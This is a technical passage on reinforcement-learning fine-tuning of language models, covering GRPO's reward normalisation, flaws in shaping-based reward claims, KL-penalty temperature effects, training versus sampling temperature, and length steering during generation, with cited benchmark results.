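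Compared with training on correctness alone, the quality score raised average accuracy on five maths benchmarks from 32.5% to 35.7% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 44.0% to 46.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 20.4% to 24.2% for an 8-billion-parameter model. The gains on five science and general reasoning benchmarks were similar. The theorem's failure does not undermine these results, because a true potential could not have helped GRPO, which uses only the reward for the whole answer.

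Chu's claim has the same fault. Chu adds a learned score for the complete answer to the reward, writes it as a sum of potential differences, and argues that the sum doesn't depend on the policy because it depends only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished answer, which the policy chooses. If that state's potential were zero, the sum would be the same for every answer to a prompt, yet Chu trains the score to separate preferred answers from rejected ones, so it works as a second reward model. The reported improvement on the MATH benchmark, from 44.5% with GRPO to 53.4%, may be real, but the optimal policy under the new reward may differ from the original one.

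### Normalising rewards within a group

GRPO's normalisation can change the objective. Subtracting the mean does not, since it shifts all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount, but dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt a different weight.

For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards multiplies the gradient of the success rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximises the sum of that quantity over the questions instead of the sum of the success rates. Both sums have the same optimum if the model can improve on every question independently, but their optima may differ if improving on one question makes the model worse at another. For example, a model that succeeds 99% and 50% of the time on two questions has a lower average success rate than one that succeeds 80% and 75% of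 the time (74.5% against 77.5%), but a higher sum of 2 arcsin √p (4.51 against 4.31).

Small groups can cause a further change when rewards take more than two values. With two answers per group, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. Suppose the narrow route in the two-route task gives a reward of 3 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, while the wide route always gives 0.5. The narrow route still averages 1, but it loses two out of three comparisons with the wide route, so the agent learns to take the wide route. The shaping theorem still holds for the reward, but the algorithm no longer maximises the average reward.

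Normalisation also enlarges small bonuses. If all eight answers in a group are correct, and four earn 0.90 for their reasoning while four earn 0.91, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as in a group with four wrong and four right answers. The weight of 0.2 on the quality score therefore does not limit its influence on questions that the model always gets right. This may be part of why the score helps, since correctness alone gives no signal on those questions.

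GRPO usually normalises the reward but not the KL penalty, so a fixed KL coefficient β does not give a fixed temperature. The effective temperature for a question is β times the standard deviation of its rewards, which is 0.5β when the model succeeds half the time and about 0.1β when it succeeds 99% of the time. The penalty therefore weakens relative to the reward as the model improves, even if β stays fixed.

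### Training temperature and sampling temperature

People who use language models also set a "temperature", which controls how randomly the trained model picks its tokens. A sampling temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The model's weights do not change, and at T = 0 the model always picks the most likely token.

Lowering β gives the reward more influence relative to the reference model, whereas lowering T exaggerates the preferences that came from both, so lowering T is not a substitute for lowering β. In the example with the flattering answer, if each answer is a single token and training used β = 2, the trained model gives the dull answer 59% of the time and the good one 41%. At T = 0 it always gives the dull answer, so its value to people drops from 0.41 to 0. Lowering β to 0.3 instead would have raised it to 0.85.

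Designers also choose the temperature at which the model samples answers during training. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites evidence that raising it delays entropy collapse but does not prevent it.

The sampling temperature used in a test affects what the test can measure about entropy. Shen trained at a temperature of 1 but tested at 0.6, which hides some of the randomness the bonus had preserved. Yu and colleagues measured both accuracy at T = 0 and how often at least one of 64 sampled answers was right. On MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model with the best accuracy at T = 0 solved 92.6% of problems within 64 tries, while two others solved 94.8% and 94.0%.

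The reweighting formula can also be applied while the model generates text, without training the model. The length value model does this by multiplying the probability of each candidate token by an exponential of the predicted value. On the 2025 AIME problems, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 60.0% with answers averaging 6,595 tokens. Training it with a direct penalty on length cut the average to 5,599 tokens and the score to 51.3%. Steering the original model during generation gave an average of 5,611 tokens and a score of 54.2%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the three-point difference is weak evidence that steering scores higher. But steering is easier to undo, because it leaves the model unchanged.
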